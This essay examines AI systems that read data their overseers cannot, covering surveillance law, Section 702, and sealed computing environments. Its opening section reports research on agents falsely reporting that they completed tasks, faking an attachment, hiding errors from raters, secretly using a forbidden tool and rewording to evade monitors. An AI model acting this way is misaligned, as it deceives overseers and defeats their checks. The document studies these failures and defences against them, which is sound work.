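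How far an overseer can rely on an AI system's own account varies widely between models. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated apps, where a user would see the agent's report but not the tool results behind it. The tests put the agents under pressure, for instance with a corrupted file, a query limit or an order from someone in authority, but always left an honest response available. Another model then compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. In the runs where it could reach a verdict, it judged none of Claude Opus 5's reports misleading, compared with 1.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 24.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible emails. The tests were designed to be difficult, so the rates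 may well be lower in ordinary use.

In another task, the user wanted the agent to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem. Another wrote a text file, gave it the label's filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task.

### Training by raters who see only part of the work

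Training a model on scores like that rewards the false report. A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has people compare a model's outputs and then adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when the raters see less than the model does. In its main example, an agent installs software and can keep error messages out of the log, which is all the rater sees. When an installation fails, the log shows an error unless the agent has hidden it. A rater who is not sceptical enough about clean logs will prefer the clean log to the one showing an error, and training then reinforces hiding errors.

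The general result follows from a short piece of bookkeeping. Let J be the true average value of a policy (a way of behaving) and J_obs its average value as it appears to the rater. The two differ by her errors:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the results, and E⁻ is the average amount by which she underestimates them. J measures how good the results are, and J_obs measures how good they look to her. RLHF maximises J_obs. Suppose the policy that looks best to her is worse than the best available one. Its J is lower but its J_obs is higher, so its E⁺ must be higher or its E⁻ lower. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, in which the agent wastes effort on proving that it did the work, for example by filling the log with detail that the rater doesn't want. They prove that at least one of the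 two must occur, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it has read. Those users could at least look up the pages. If Alice's company trained its assistant on her ratings, she would be judging answers based on files she isn't allowed to open, and she might give a top rating to a well-phrased answer based on the wrong Ben's file.

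One remedy is to model what the rater believes and correct for it. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, this correction led to the best policy in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three to luck. The correction cannot recover everything, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, and no number of ratings can reveal how the rater would value the two separately. It also requires knowing the rater's beliefs precisely. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) relaxes this requirement. It also describes an earlier case in which people watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and rewarded the robot for it.

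Experiments show the same tendency in language models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF raised evaluators' approval of a model's answers without a matching rise in correctness. The evaluators' error rate increased from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent on question answering and from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent on programming.

Models rewarded only for the final result can learn to cheat almost every time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, gave three small models a search task and a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. Before training, the models used the tool on fewer than 1 per cent of questions. After training that rewarded task success alone, they used it on at least 99.7 per cent, and on between 5 and 15 per cent they also passed the result off as an ordinary web search.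 Adding a second model that watched for cheating, but was not itself trained, failed to prevent this in two of the three models. In such cases, cheating often fell at first and then returned as the models found wordings that got past the monitor.

Li and colleagues then trained the monitor alongside the agent. The monitor reads the full record of what the agent did and must quote the passage that shows the deception. A separate verifier checks that the quotation is real and supports the accusation. Use of the forbidden tool fell to almost nothing in all three models, and they answered more questions correctly without it than they had before any training. A monitor weaker than the agent worked about as well. In role-playing tests, where the agent had a mistake or a bad motive to hide, deception fell only to between 6 and 9 per cent. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer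 than the leading systems, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a more capable agent.

The method works only if the monitor can read everything the agent read. If the overseer cannot see some of that data, the deployer still has to give the monitor access to it. The overseer then depends on the monitor much as she depended on the agent, unless she can check the monitor's findings without seeing the data.

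## Whether a machine may read what people may not

A deployer needs a reason to give an assistant or a monitor data that its overseer is not allowed to open. The boldest reason offered is that a machine cannot invade anyone's privacy by reading, so it can be allowed to read everything.

In December 2005, President George W. Bush admitted that he had ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some communications without court orders. That month Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, argued in the *Washington Post* that US surveillance law was too restrictive. His central claim was that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". He reasoned that a computer is not sentient and that, by sifting messages for names, addresses and phone numbers, it keeps most messages from reaching an intelligence officer. The law professor Daniel Solove quoted the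 article at length in a critical post for his training company, TeachPrivacy.

The argument seems even stronger for Alice's company. Posner's officers would eventually read whatever the computer picked out, but nobody reads the complaint file after the assistant does. This keeps a curious manager from reading about Ben's namesake or the person who complained about him.

The number of people whose messages stay private depends on how often the machine raises false alarms. Suppose a program screens the messages of 100 million people, 100 of whom are planning an attack. It finds all 100 and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Officers then read the messages of about 100,100 people. Posner would be right that the machine had kept 99.9 per cent of the population's messages from human eyes, but about 100,000 of the people whose messages were read would be innocent.

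Solove finds Posner's claim hard to reconcile with Posner's 2004 ruling that disclosing medical records could invade patients' privacy even if nobody could identify them. The two positions are closer than they look, because people would have read the medical records with the names removed, whereas no person reads most of the intercepted messages, even though they include names. Posner seems to have thought that privacy depends more on whether a person reads the information than on whether it identifies someone.

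### Müller's dilemma

The philosopher Vincent Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, set out to show that a machine's reading breaches privacy whatever the machine is like. His target was data mining, which searches large collections of data for patterns that nobody had in mind when storing them. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Data mining systematically analyses the data of US citizens and others.
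2. The machine doing the analysis either understands the data or does not.
3. If it understands, it has breached privacy.
4. If it does not understand, a human being must complete the analysis, and that breaches privacy.
5. Therefore data mining breaches our privacy.

The argument is valid, so any fault must lie in a premise. To support the first, Müller describes US programmes of the time, such as Total Information Awareness, a 2002 proposal to combine bank, tax, medical, phone and travel records and search them for signs of terrorism. The government cancelled it in 2003 after public criticism, but a classified annex to the cancellation order let parts of the work continue. The second premise is nearly self-evident, though Müller allows for a grey area between understanding and not understanding.

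The third premise is weaker than it looks. Müller supports it with an account of privacy in which a violation occurs only if someone understands the information. That makes understanding necessary for a violation, but the premise holds only if understanding by a machine is sufficient. Posner could reply that a computer is not "someone", however well it understands.

The fourth premise depended on the technology of 2007, when Müller wrote the paper. Nearly everyone agreed that computers did not understand anything, and the philosopher John Searle had argued that being a computer was not enough for understanding. Data mining produced probabilities and many false positives, so the experts Müller cites wanted a person to review the results before anyone acted on them. He mentions a US list of terrorism suspects with 325,000 names, which officials said belonged to more than 200,000 people. He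 points out that nearly all of these people must have been innocent.

Present language models are hard to place on either side of this dilemma, because philosophers still dispute whether they understand, and Searle's argument, if sound, applies to them as much as to the programs of 1980. But the fourth premise fails in either case, because a model can now complete the analysis itself. Alice's assistant read the complaint, drew a conclusion about Ben and changed its recommendation, and no human opened the file. If the assistant understood what it read, the third premise applies, and one has to decide whether a machine can be "someone". If it did not, then nobody understood the file, and on Müller's account there was no breach, even though Ben lost the assignment.

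Another of Müller's claims still holds after this change. He argues that a machine's flag alone does not justify a person in opening the suspect's data, since otherwise a search could supply its own warrant. That argument depends on how often the machine is wrong, not on whether it understands anything.

### Consequences, scale and the feeling of being watched

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that people have reason to care about a program reading their data to the extent that the reading has real consequences for them, whether or not the program understands what it reads. It quotes Heather MacDonald of the Manhattan Institute, who defended the computer screening of airline passengers on the ground that the computer "has no idea what those zeros and ones represent". The ACLU replies that a more intelligent program would merely read more accurately. A crude program might take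 a banker's sarcastic remark about globalisation literally and label him an activist, while a more sophisticated one would recognise the sarcasm.

Posner's phrase "as such" allows for this. He could accept that misusing the data would be harmful and still say that the law should control only its use, not the machine's reading of it. He did want to limit the government to using the data for national security. Solove doubts that such a limit would hold, because the line between national security and ordinary crime is unclear and governments have committed many abuses in the name of national security. A limit on use is also hard to enforce if the people who should enforce it cannot see what the machine has read.

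The ACLU describes a case in which two US senators asked the NSA how many Americans it had eavesdropped on. The agency refused to tell them, in part because it said that finding out would violate Americans' privacy. The ACLU suspects that computers had scanned many messages that no person had reviewed, and that somebody would have had to read them to count the Americans. If so, the agency was using the privacy benefit of machine reading as a reason not to answer to Congress. Agencies can give that reason more often as machines do more of the reading.

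Another problem with Posner's argument is that it relies on comparing a computer reading a message with an officer reading it, when the realistic alternative for most messages was that nobody would read them. Calo (2010), in *Peeping HALs*, traces this point to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. In 1976 Weizenbaum suggested that many governments did little surveillance perhaps only because it took so much manpower, since a human agent had to listen to every tapped call. He predicted that speech recognition would remove that limit.

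In *AI and Spying* (2025), Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which records what they say. Computers made surveillance cheap years ago, but spying on whole populations remained impractical because, even when software could recognise the words, people had to sort through the conversations and make sense of them. Language models can now summarise those conversations and organise them by topic. A government could ask a model who is planning to attend a protest and have it search conversations recorded long before the government thought to ask. An employer with an assistant that reads all staff messages could ask it who has been discussing a pay claim.

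Some of the harm may occur even if no human ever reads the data. Calo draws on research showing that people respond to machines with faces, voices or natural conversation as if another person were present. Such a machine can therefore take away someone's solitude, and the freedom to be curious that goes with it, even if it records nothing. Today's assistants converse far better than the machines of 2010, so the effect may well be stronger now. Schneier adds that people who know they are under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves, though he does not measure how much. At Alice's company, an employee who knew that the assistant used sealed complaints to choose staff for clients might hesitate to file one.

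### A system denied the data cannot do the job

A better defence of asymmetric access is that, although machine reading has drawbacks, some tasks depend on facts that most people should not see. A system without those facts will do the tasks badly, like the assistant that could average only the nine salaries open to Alice.

The fullest version of this argument about intelligence work is in Feldman's *The Collection Fallacy* (2026). Training a model on the open internet teaches it very little about a particular agency's objectives, but further training on the agency's own data can teach it the agency's tasks. Feldman argues that if the law prevents this further training, agencies will buy commercial models they cannot inspect or adapt, while rival states build models designed for espionage and war.

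Usefulness is a reason to let the system read the data, but not to prevent everyone else from checking the result. Alice's company could have the head of personnel review any recommendation that drew on a sealed complaint. This would take time and reveal Alice's question to the head of personnel, but nobody new would see the file. The argument from usefulness is therefore strongest for data that no human may read, because nobody could do such a review.

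It also assumes that more data leads to better answers. In Ben's case, the assistant would have given better advice without the file. Across many requests, sealed files will supply some true warnings and some false ones, and a company can find out which have more effect only if someone compares the advice with the files.

#### Contestability

The person with the strongest motive to find a mistake is usually the one it harms. A 1973 report to the US Secretary of Health, which Müller quotes, set out five guidelines for organisations that keep personal records:

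- They must not keep the existence of any such record system secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop information given for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- People must be able to correct a record about themselves.
- The organisation must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

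Ben's case shows a gap in these guidelines. If he asks the company what the complaint file contains about him, the truthful answer is "nothing". He also has no record to correct, because the file may describe his namesake accurately. The namesake could object under the third guideline that a complaint made for disciplinary purposes has been used for staffing, but he has not lost an assignment, so he has little reason to ask. Only the fifth guideline covers the actual mistake, and it leaves the company to deal with it. To protect Ben, the rule would have to cover every record the system used in a decision about him, including records about other people. How far the law already gives him a right to an explanation is a separate question.

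#### Power

Whoever controls a system that reads everything can ask it anything. Solove objects that Posner ignores how much power this gives a government. The manpower Weizenbaum described was a practical check as well as an expense. A government that wanted every call monitored had to recruit people to do it, and some of them might refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. An assistant that reads across compartments removes this check, as well as the limit on what any one insider knows.

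Müller's objection applies even if a democratic government or a decent employer can be trusted with the power. He argues that privacy is a right, which the person concerned can waive and the law can override in defined circumstances, and that good intentions do neither. Because people will never agree about the agency's motives, he assumes for the sake of argument that they are wholly benevolent. The sealed complaint file supports him to the extent that nobody at the company wished Ben any harm.

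#### Secret evidence

The closest legal comparison is secret evidence, which a court or agency uses to make a decision although the affected person may not see it. The arguments resemble those about the complaint file. Disclosure could expose an informant, but without it the person cannot point out that the informant is lying or has identified the wrong person.

Courts that permit secret evidence usually have a judge read it. Britain also appoints security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, who see the material and argue on behalf of the person who cannot. Asymmetric access can be worse for the affected person, because the official who makes the decision may not have read the evidence either. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, reports the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's worry that an algorithm could add an American to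 a no-fly list without any human involvement. The traveller might learn of this only at the airport, and no official would have read the messages that led to the listing.

The comparison has limits. A no-fly listing restricts a person's freedom to travel, and nobody would appoint a special advocate for every staffing decision. But secret evidence is tolerable, if at all, because someone independent reads it, and a company can arrange that fairly cheaply.

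### When an agency has "collected" a message

US intelligence agencies have had to turn these arguments into working definitions. Their rules on information about "US persons", chiefly citizens and permanent residents, take effect when an agency collects that information, so the definition of "collects" determines when the rules apply.

The Department of Defense's *DoD 5240.1-R* (1982) came close to Posner's view more than twenty years before he published it. The regulation, which covered the NSA, counted information as collected only when an employee received it for use in official duties. It defined an employee as a person, so a computer could not be the recipient. Electronic data also had to be in "intelligible form". The Federation of American Scientists concluded that intercepting a telephone call was not collecting it. An intelligence document published by The Intercept (2014) described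 collection as "gathering, plus" some act showing an intention to use or keep the information.

In 2016 the department replaced the regulation with a new manual, DoD Manual 5240.01. The Department of Defense (2016) explained that since 1982 information technology had changed intelligence work and raised new privacy questions. According to Techdirt's *Pentagon Issues First Update To Domestic Surveillance Guidelines In 35 Years* (2016), the most significant change was that data now counts as collected "upon receipt", which starts the limit on how long an agency may keep it. Feldman gives this limit as five years for information about US persons that nobody has yet evaluated.

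Suppose an agency's computer stores an American's email on 1 March and an analyst opens it on 1 June.

| Event | Collection under the 1982 regulation? | Collection under the 2016 manual? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The computer stores the email on 1 March | No | Yes, and the retention period begins |
| The analyst opens it on 1 June | Yes | The agency collected it in March |
| Only software ever reads it | Arguably never | Yes, on 1 March |

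The last row matters for AI because, under the older wording, an agency could have let a model read stored messages indefinitely while claiming it had not collected them. Under the 2016 manual, whether data counts as collected no longer depends on a human reading it, although the manual still exempts data that only passes through a system or that someone views without saving or using it.

### Models trained on secrets

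Neither definition was written for a system that learns from documents and then works without access to them. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (November 2024) applies the existing rules to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's assistants.

An agency that acquires a commercial model has generally not collected the personal data in its training set. The answer depends mainly on whether the agency can access the data in its original form and has the authority and intention to do so. Prompting a model, however, can lead to collection. Suppose an analyst asks a model about an American citizen, and it supplies an address that the agency did not have. If the analyst saves or uses the address, the agency has presumptively collected it. If the agency already held the address, there is normally no new collection.

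The guidance is strictest for agencies that fine-tune a model on their own protected data or connect a model to such data. These agencies must follow their existing rules on using, searching, keeping and sharing the data, and the search rules may apply to every prompt. Under the guidance, agencies should also explore ways to trace information about US persons in an answer back to the model and the activity that produced it.

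Feldman thinks the part on commercial models is sensible but the part on fine-tuning is unworkable, because the rules were written for databases. If one training document reaches its deletion date, the agency may have to discard the whole model, since nobody can reliably remove its influence without retraining. Analysts must justify a database search in writing, but a prompt to a fine-tuned model does not look up a record. Under the sharing rules, everyone who used the model would need the right to see its entire training set, perhaps millions of documents.

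The last of these consequences, which Feldman presents as a defect, is also the simplest safeguard against asymmetric access. If only people who may read all the training documents can use the model, it cannot reveal anything from them that its user is not allowed to check. The rule is coherent, but it would be very burdensome and, for a large agency, probably impossible to follow.

Feldman proposes a safe harbour with lighter rules for models that pass tests for memorised text and filter out personal information. In the longer term, Feldman wants the law to distinguish storing a document from learning from it, and argues that "compliance should attach to what the user sees". Feldman admits that no single safeguard against memorisation is perfect but argues that several together can make the risk small. Feldman may be right about leaks, but Alice's assistant would pass such a test, because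 she saw nothing from the complaint file. A rule that covers only what users see would miss restricted facts that change a recommendation without appearing in it.

Feldman also regrets that the guidance favours retrieval over fine-tuning, since retrieval can be slower and may produce less fluent answers. But retrieval looks better for accountability, because the documents stay separate from the model, so an agency can delete one of them or record which ones the model received.

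### Searching what the agencies already hold

The most active dispute concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The section lets agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans, from US companies without an individual warrant. Before each search of these communications, an analyst must have a foreign-intelligence purpose, choose terms that are not too broad and record a factual justification.

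In 2023 the NSA exempted automated "processing" from its definition of a search, and the surveillance court approved the change. As *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains, software may label and organise raw messages without a justification for each one. The exemption ends when the software presents information for a person to inspect or makes "affirmative use" of it without a person involved. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that processes messages as they arrive but returns them only when an analyst runs a search that meets the rules.

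The court thus accepted half of Posner's argument. It considers machine sorting a minor intrusion as long as the results stay in the machine, and thinks such sorting may even protect privacy. But once the results are used, the court treats an algorithm's inspection like an analyst's. The note proposes a general test of "human observability", under which automated processing needs closer scrutiny once it has an effect that people can observe, such as a name on a no-fly list. By this test, the assistant's use of the complaint file would deserve scrutiny, because its recommendation to Alice was observable even though the file was not. The test fits Ben's case better than Posner's or Müller's, but it would not by itself give him a way to learn about the file.

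The same rules make it difficult for an AI system to start a search. An analyst has to give reasons before seeing any data, which current systems probably cannot do, according to the note. A human therefore stays involved. The court required this because it was applying the statute, not because it had any particular faith in human judgement.

Courts disagree about whether searching for an American's messages needs separate constitutional review. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court held that each such search must be reasonable in itself, and suggested that the search might require a warrant. The surveillance court held in 2024 that the programme's safeguards, taken together, were enough.

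Congress has not settled the matter. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Reformers want, at a minimum, to require a warrant based on probable cause before the FBI gets access to the information (Guariglia, 2026, *Keep Pushing*). Supporters hope to renew the law through the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). They again argue that the programme is useful. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the government's figure that more than 60 per cent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme. That shows the data is valuable, but not how much would be lost if agents needed a warrant to search it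 for information about Americans.

The same article gives the FBI's own count of its searches for Americans' data, which fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024 and rose to 7,413 in 2025. Such counts and a warrant requirement both cover only searches. Under the definition of "search" that the court approved for the NSA, a model could label and organise all the Americans' messages in the agency's Section 702 data without conducting a search.

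## Sealed environments in which only the model reads the data

The head of personnel at Alice's company could open the complaint file, but in some designs nobody can open the data. These designs suit people who need an answer that depends on each other's secrets but do not trust each other with them. Traditionally, they would hire a lawyer or an auditor to read everything and report only the conclusion. A language model could do the reading instead, and its operator could then erase everything it had read, which is not possible with a human reader.

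### A model as the go-between

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, call such an arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment (TCME). Their first example is the millionaires' problem, an old puzzle in cryptography. Two people want to know which of them has more money without disclosing how much they have. In a TCME, they first agree on four things:

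- a model, such as Google's openly available Gemma
- a prompt, which tells the model to answer "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise
- a limit on the input: A and B must be 32-bit integers
- a limit on the output: only the words "first" and "second" may leave the environment

Each person then sends in the size of their fortune. The model reads both figures and answers, and a filter checks that the answer is one of the two permitted words. If the model wrote out one of the fortunes instead, the filter would block it. The two people receive the answer, and the environment erases the figures.

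A sealed environment works only under three conditions. The model must retain nothing from one use to the next. Information must enter and leave only by routes the parties fixed in advance, and the parties must be able to verify those routes, the model and the prompt. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a physical version in which the model is a chip that the parties X-ray and compare with its blueprints. The chip sits in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and its memory is erased when it loses power. They conceded in 2025 that all three conditions were only partly achievable.

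The output limit restricts only what a single answer reveals, so a user can learn more by combining many answers. Suppose B leaves her figure in the environment and A may ask as often as he likes, with a made-up fortune each time. He can halve the remaining range with every question and find any 32-bit figure in 32 questions. A model that retains nothing between questions cannot detect this, so something outside the model has to count them.

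Secure multi-party computation can solve the millionaires' problem without a trusted go-between. The parties exchange encrypted messages to compute an agreed result without seeing each other's inputs.

| | Secure multi-party computation | TCME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What keeps the inputs secret | Hard mathematical problems, or parties that do not collude | Isolated hardware, a filter and erasure |
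| What makes the answer correct | A proof that the protocol computes the agreed function | The model's ability at the task |
| Suitable tasks | Those that a circuit of simple operations can express | Those that people can describe in words |
| Cost depends on | The size of the circuit | The cost of running the model on the input |

Shumailov and colleagues describe the TCME's guarantees as "more heuristic and thus weaker". They accept this because nobody can write a circuit for a question such as whether two research groups are working on the same idea. For well-defined tasks, a model can be a worse choice than an ordinary program. A program can check perfectly whether a colouring of a network gives any two connected points the same colour. Shumailov and colleagues gave this task to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, which was right only 35 per cent of the time. Current models are far stronger.

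The weaker guarantee makes erasure a bigger problem. A protocol that provably computes the right function leaves less to review afterwards, although it would still give the wrong answer about Ben if somebody gave it the wrong Ben's file. A model can also misread the right file. In another of the paper's examples, a regulator and a business let a model inspect the business's code and databases for badly protected personal data. The model reports to them only if it finds a violation, so if it misses one, the regulator can't distinguish the business from one that complies.

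### What attestation proves

The sealed box would most likely be a trusted execution environment, which is meant to keep out even the machine's operator. Somebody who is about to send it a secret needs to know what software is running inside. The hardware answers with an attestation, a signed statement about that software:

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The sender supplies the nonce, a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. The hardware computes a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs the hash and the nonce with a key that never leaves the chip. The sender checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the software the parties agreed on.

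An attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is any good. The sender also has to trust the manufacturer. An attacker outside the sealed environment may still learn something, for instance by timing the model, since longer answers take longer to write.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version with Intel and Nvidia hardware and three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems. They tested it on three tasks:

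- answering questions about a document without revealing certain names, places and dates in it
- finding what several private collections have in common, such as the classes of drug that three parties all prescribe
- answering questions from a private database

Sealing the hardware does not stop a model from repeating a secret in its answer, and free-text answers cannot be limited to two words. Duddu and He therefore trained the models to withhold secrets even when an adversary disturbed their internal activity to provoke a leak. They also added a second model that checks every answer and rewrites any that still reveals a secret.

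Together, the two defences cut the share of cases in which hostile questions extracted secrets from 49 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and task, down to 0 to 4 per cent. Accuracy on the three tasks mostly stayed close to the original, though one model's score for finding common categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64. An answer took 2 or 3 seconds to produce and 8.6 seconds to check, and rewriting one took another 29 seconds. The attestations added less than 0.2 per cent to the running time. By comparison, Duddu and He cite a cryptographic system that needs about five minutes to produce each token from a model of similar size.

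The leak rates are a lower bound because the tests counted only the names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that a detection program had marked in advance. The tests would not have counted a sentence such as "he shouted at a client" as a leak, because it contains none of these.

Hiding which records the model uses can also make its mistakes harder to trace. If the model fetched only the relevant records, the server's operator could learn something from which ones it fetched. Duddu and He therefore have the model read every record in a fixed order for every question, which cut an observer's chance of picking out a relevant record from 63 to 5 per cent. But a list of the records read is then useless for finding the cause of a wrong answer, because it always contains the whole database. The method also becomes impractical beyond about 100,000 records.

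### Selling an idea without giving it away

An intermediary that forgets what it has read is particularly useful to inventors, who have to describe an idea before anyone will pay for it, even though a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow identified this disclosure paradox around 1960. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) illustrates it with John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. Once he had shown officials how it worked, they had little incentive to pay him, and he spent forty years trying to collect his reward. Patents and non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) help only after an idea has been misused, and only if the inventor can detect and prove the misuse.

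Suppose an invention is worth £1 million with an investor's backing and £400,000 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the investor could hear the idea and use it for nothing. The inventor therefore keeps quiet and settles for £400,000, and the investor gets nothing. Under an NDAI agreement, they proceed as follows:

1. Each sends an AI agent into a trusted execution environment. The inventor's agent has the invention, and the investor's agent has a spending limit.
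2. The inventor's agent discloses the invention to the investor's agent.
3. The agents bargain over the extra £600,000 that the investment would create. An equal split gives a price of £400,000 + £300,000 = £700,000.
4. If both agents accept, the environment releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, it deletes the session.

If the inventor could realise a fraction α of the value on their own, the price is (1 + α)/2 of the full value. Both sides gain from the agreement, so it is in the inventor's interest to disclose everything.

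The inventor could instead use cryptography to prove selected facts about the invention. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer may not know which facts to ask for. For example, a buyer who learns only that an invention lifts 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. An agent that sees the whole invention would not make that mistake. It might still misjudge the price, but the spending limit caps any overpayment, and the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low.

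Real hardware can also fail, so Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among environments from different providers, in such a way that k of them would have to collude to steal it. Let p be the chance of detecting each breach and C the penalty. The secret is safe if its value is at most

Φ = k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that nobody detects any of the k breaches. (An intermediate line in the paper uses a different probability, which does not lead to this formula.) The protection depends heavily on breaches leaving evidence. With p = 0.5 and k = 3, the arrangement protects secrets worth up to 21 times the penalty, but with p = 0.1 and the same k, the limit falls to about 1.1 times.

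An agent's mistakes may leave no evidence. After a deal, the investor can examine the invention and find out whether the agent overpaid. But if the agent wrongly rejects a valuable invention, the environment deletes the session, and the investor never learns what the agent turned down. The inventor cannot tell whether the idea was poor or the agent misunderstood it.

### Whether agents trust the box

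An NDAI agreement works only if the inventor's agent discloses the invention inside the environment. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten language models. Each model played the inventor's agent and replied once to a buyer's agent that asked for full technical details. Another model scored how much the reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Each model was run five times on every combination of ten inventions and four conditions, for 2,000 runs in total. The agents were not really in a sealed environment, and the researchers made up the attestation results.

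| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
| --- | --- |
| It is not sealed | 0.303 |
| It is sealed | 0.445 |
| It is sealed, and an attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| It is sealed, but the attestation check fails | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim that the environment was sealed raised disclosure by almost half. A successful check added little on average because the models reacted differently. Disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fell from 0.75 to 0.22 for GPT-4o. More than half of GPT-4o's replies after a successful check disclosed nothing. GPT-4o may have been reacting to having to run a check, whatever its result. The study can't rule this out because it had no condition with an uninformative check. All ten models disclosed less when the check failed than when they had only the claim.

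A model receives an attestation result as text in its input, so somebody who wanted to steal the invention could run the agent on an ordinary server and supply the words "attestation valid". The inventor is safer checking the attestation with separate software before sending the agent anything secret.

Bottazzi and Park also explain that they avoided a real sealed environment because it would have added time and cost, and because they could not have scored the agents' replies without seeing them. A company evaluating its own negotiating agent in use would face the same scoring problem.

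### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Sealed environments already process everyday requests. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which the company introduced in 2024, runs AI tasks that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes its extension in 2026 to Google's data centres and lists five requirements:

- *Stateless computation*: the servers use personal data only to answer the request and then keep none of it.
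- *Enforceable guarantees*: the technology enforces the privacy promises, so users need not rely on company policy.
- *No privileged runtime access*: no member of staff can get round the protections, even to fix a fault.
- *Non-targetability*: an attacker cannot go after one chosen user without attacking the system broadly.
- *Verifiable transparency*: outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

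Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out keeping data after the response, "including via logging or for debugging". This ban covers the records engineers would normally use to investigate a mistake. Apple also left out remote login and interactive debugging tools, according to a passage that Gruber (2024) quotes.

Outsiders can verify a good deal about the software. Apple publishes the software images, and a user's device sends data only to a server that can prove it is running one of them (Willison, 2024). For the servers in Google's data centres, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware. It also promises researchers access to live servers in a research mode and pays for the flaws they find. In August 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reported one such payment to an outside researcher.

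Security checks on a sealed environment don't show whether the AI's answers are right. An independent auditor examines how Apple sets up and protects the servers in its sealed environment, and Apple publishes a new report each quarter. But Apple states that the auditor gives no opinion or assurance about its AI services. Reviews can also leave out parts of the environment itself. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days assessing Google's similar service, Private AI Compute, but the underlying AMD-based platform was outside the assessment's scope.

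Erasure is a small drawback for most of Apple's users. If the service summarises a message wrongly, the user can check the summary against the original on her phone. Alice could not check a sealed service's advice this way if it was based on files she isn't allowed to open.

### Erasure and evidence

Suppose Alice's company and two others pool their complaint files in a sealed environment. When a company asks about an employee, the model may answer only "suitable" or "not suitable". Alice asks about Ben. The model confuses him with someone else of the same name and answers "not suitable", and the environment erases the session, as intended. When Ben objects, the company can prove that the agreed software was running, but it cannot find out which complaint led to the answer, because the deletion removed the records an investigator would need.

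The complaint still exists, because the environment deleted only its own copy, but the link between the complaint and the answer is missing. The attestations that Duddu and He designed could preserve that link. Their hardware signs a record that ties together hashes of the model, the prompt, the inputs and the output. An investigator who later obtains the original complaint files can hash them and confirm that they are the ones the model read. She can then rerun the request with and without a particular complaint. This requires somebody to have kept the model and the companies to have kept exact copies of their files, since changing a single comma would produce a different hash.

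A hash can reveal the private value behind it if that value is easy to guess, although Duddu and He write that a hash reveals nothing about it. A fortune stored as a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer can hash all of them within minutes to find the one that matches. The usual remedy is to attach a long random number to the value before hashing it, and to keep that number secret until a review.

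A receipt is one of several things the parties could keep:

| What they keep | Who could hold it | What a reviewer could learn | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed receipt | The user, the affected person or a regulator | Which model, inputs and output belong together | It does not contain the data |
| Original files | Their owners | What the model read, if a receipt confirms it | An owner may lose or change them |
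| Encrypted copy of the session | Several keyholders | Everything the model read and wrote | Keyholders may collude, or a court may order them to open it |
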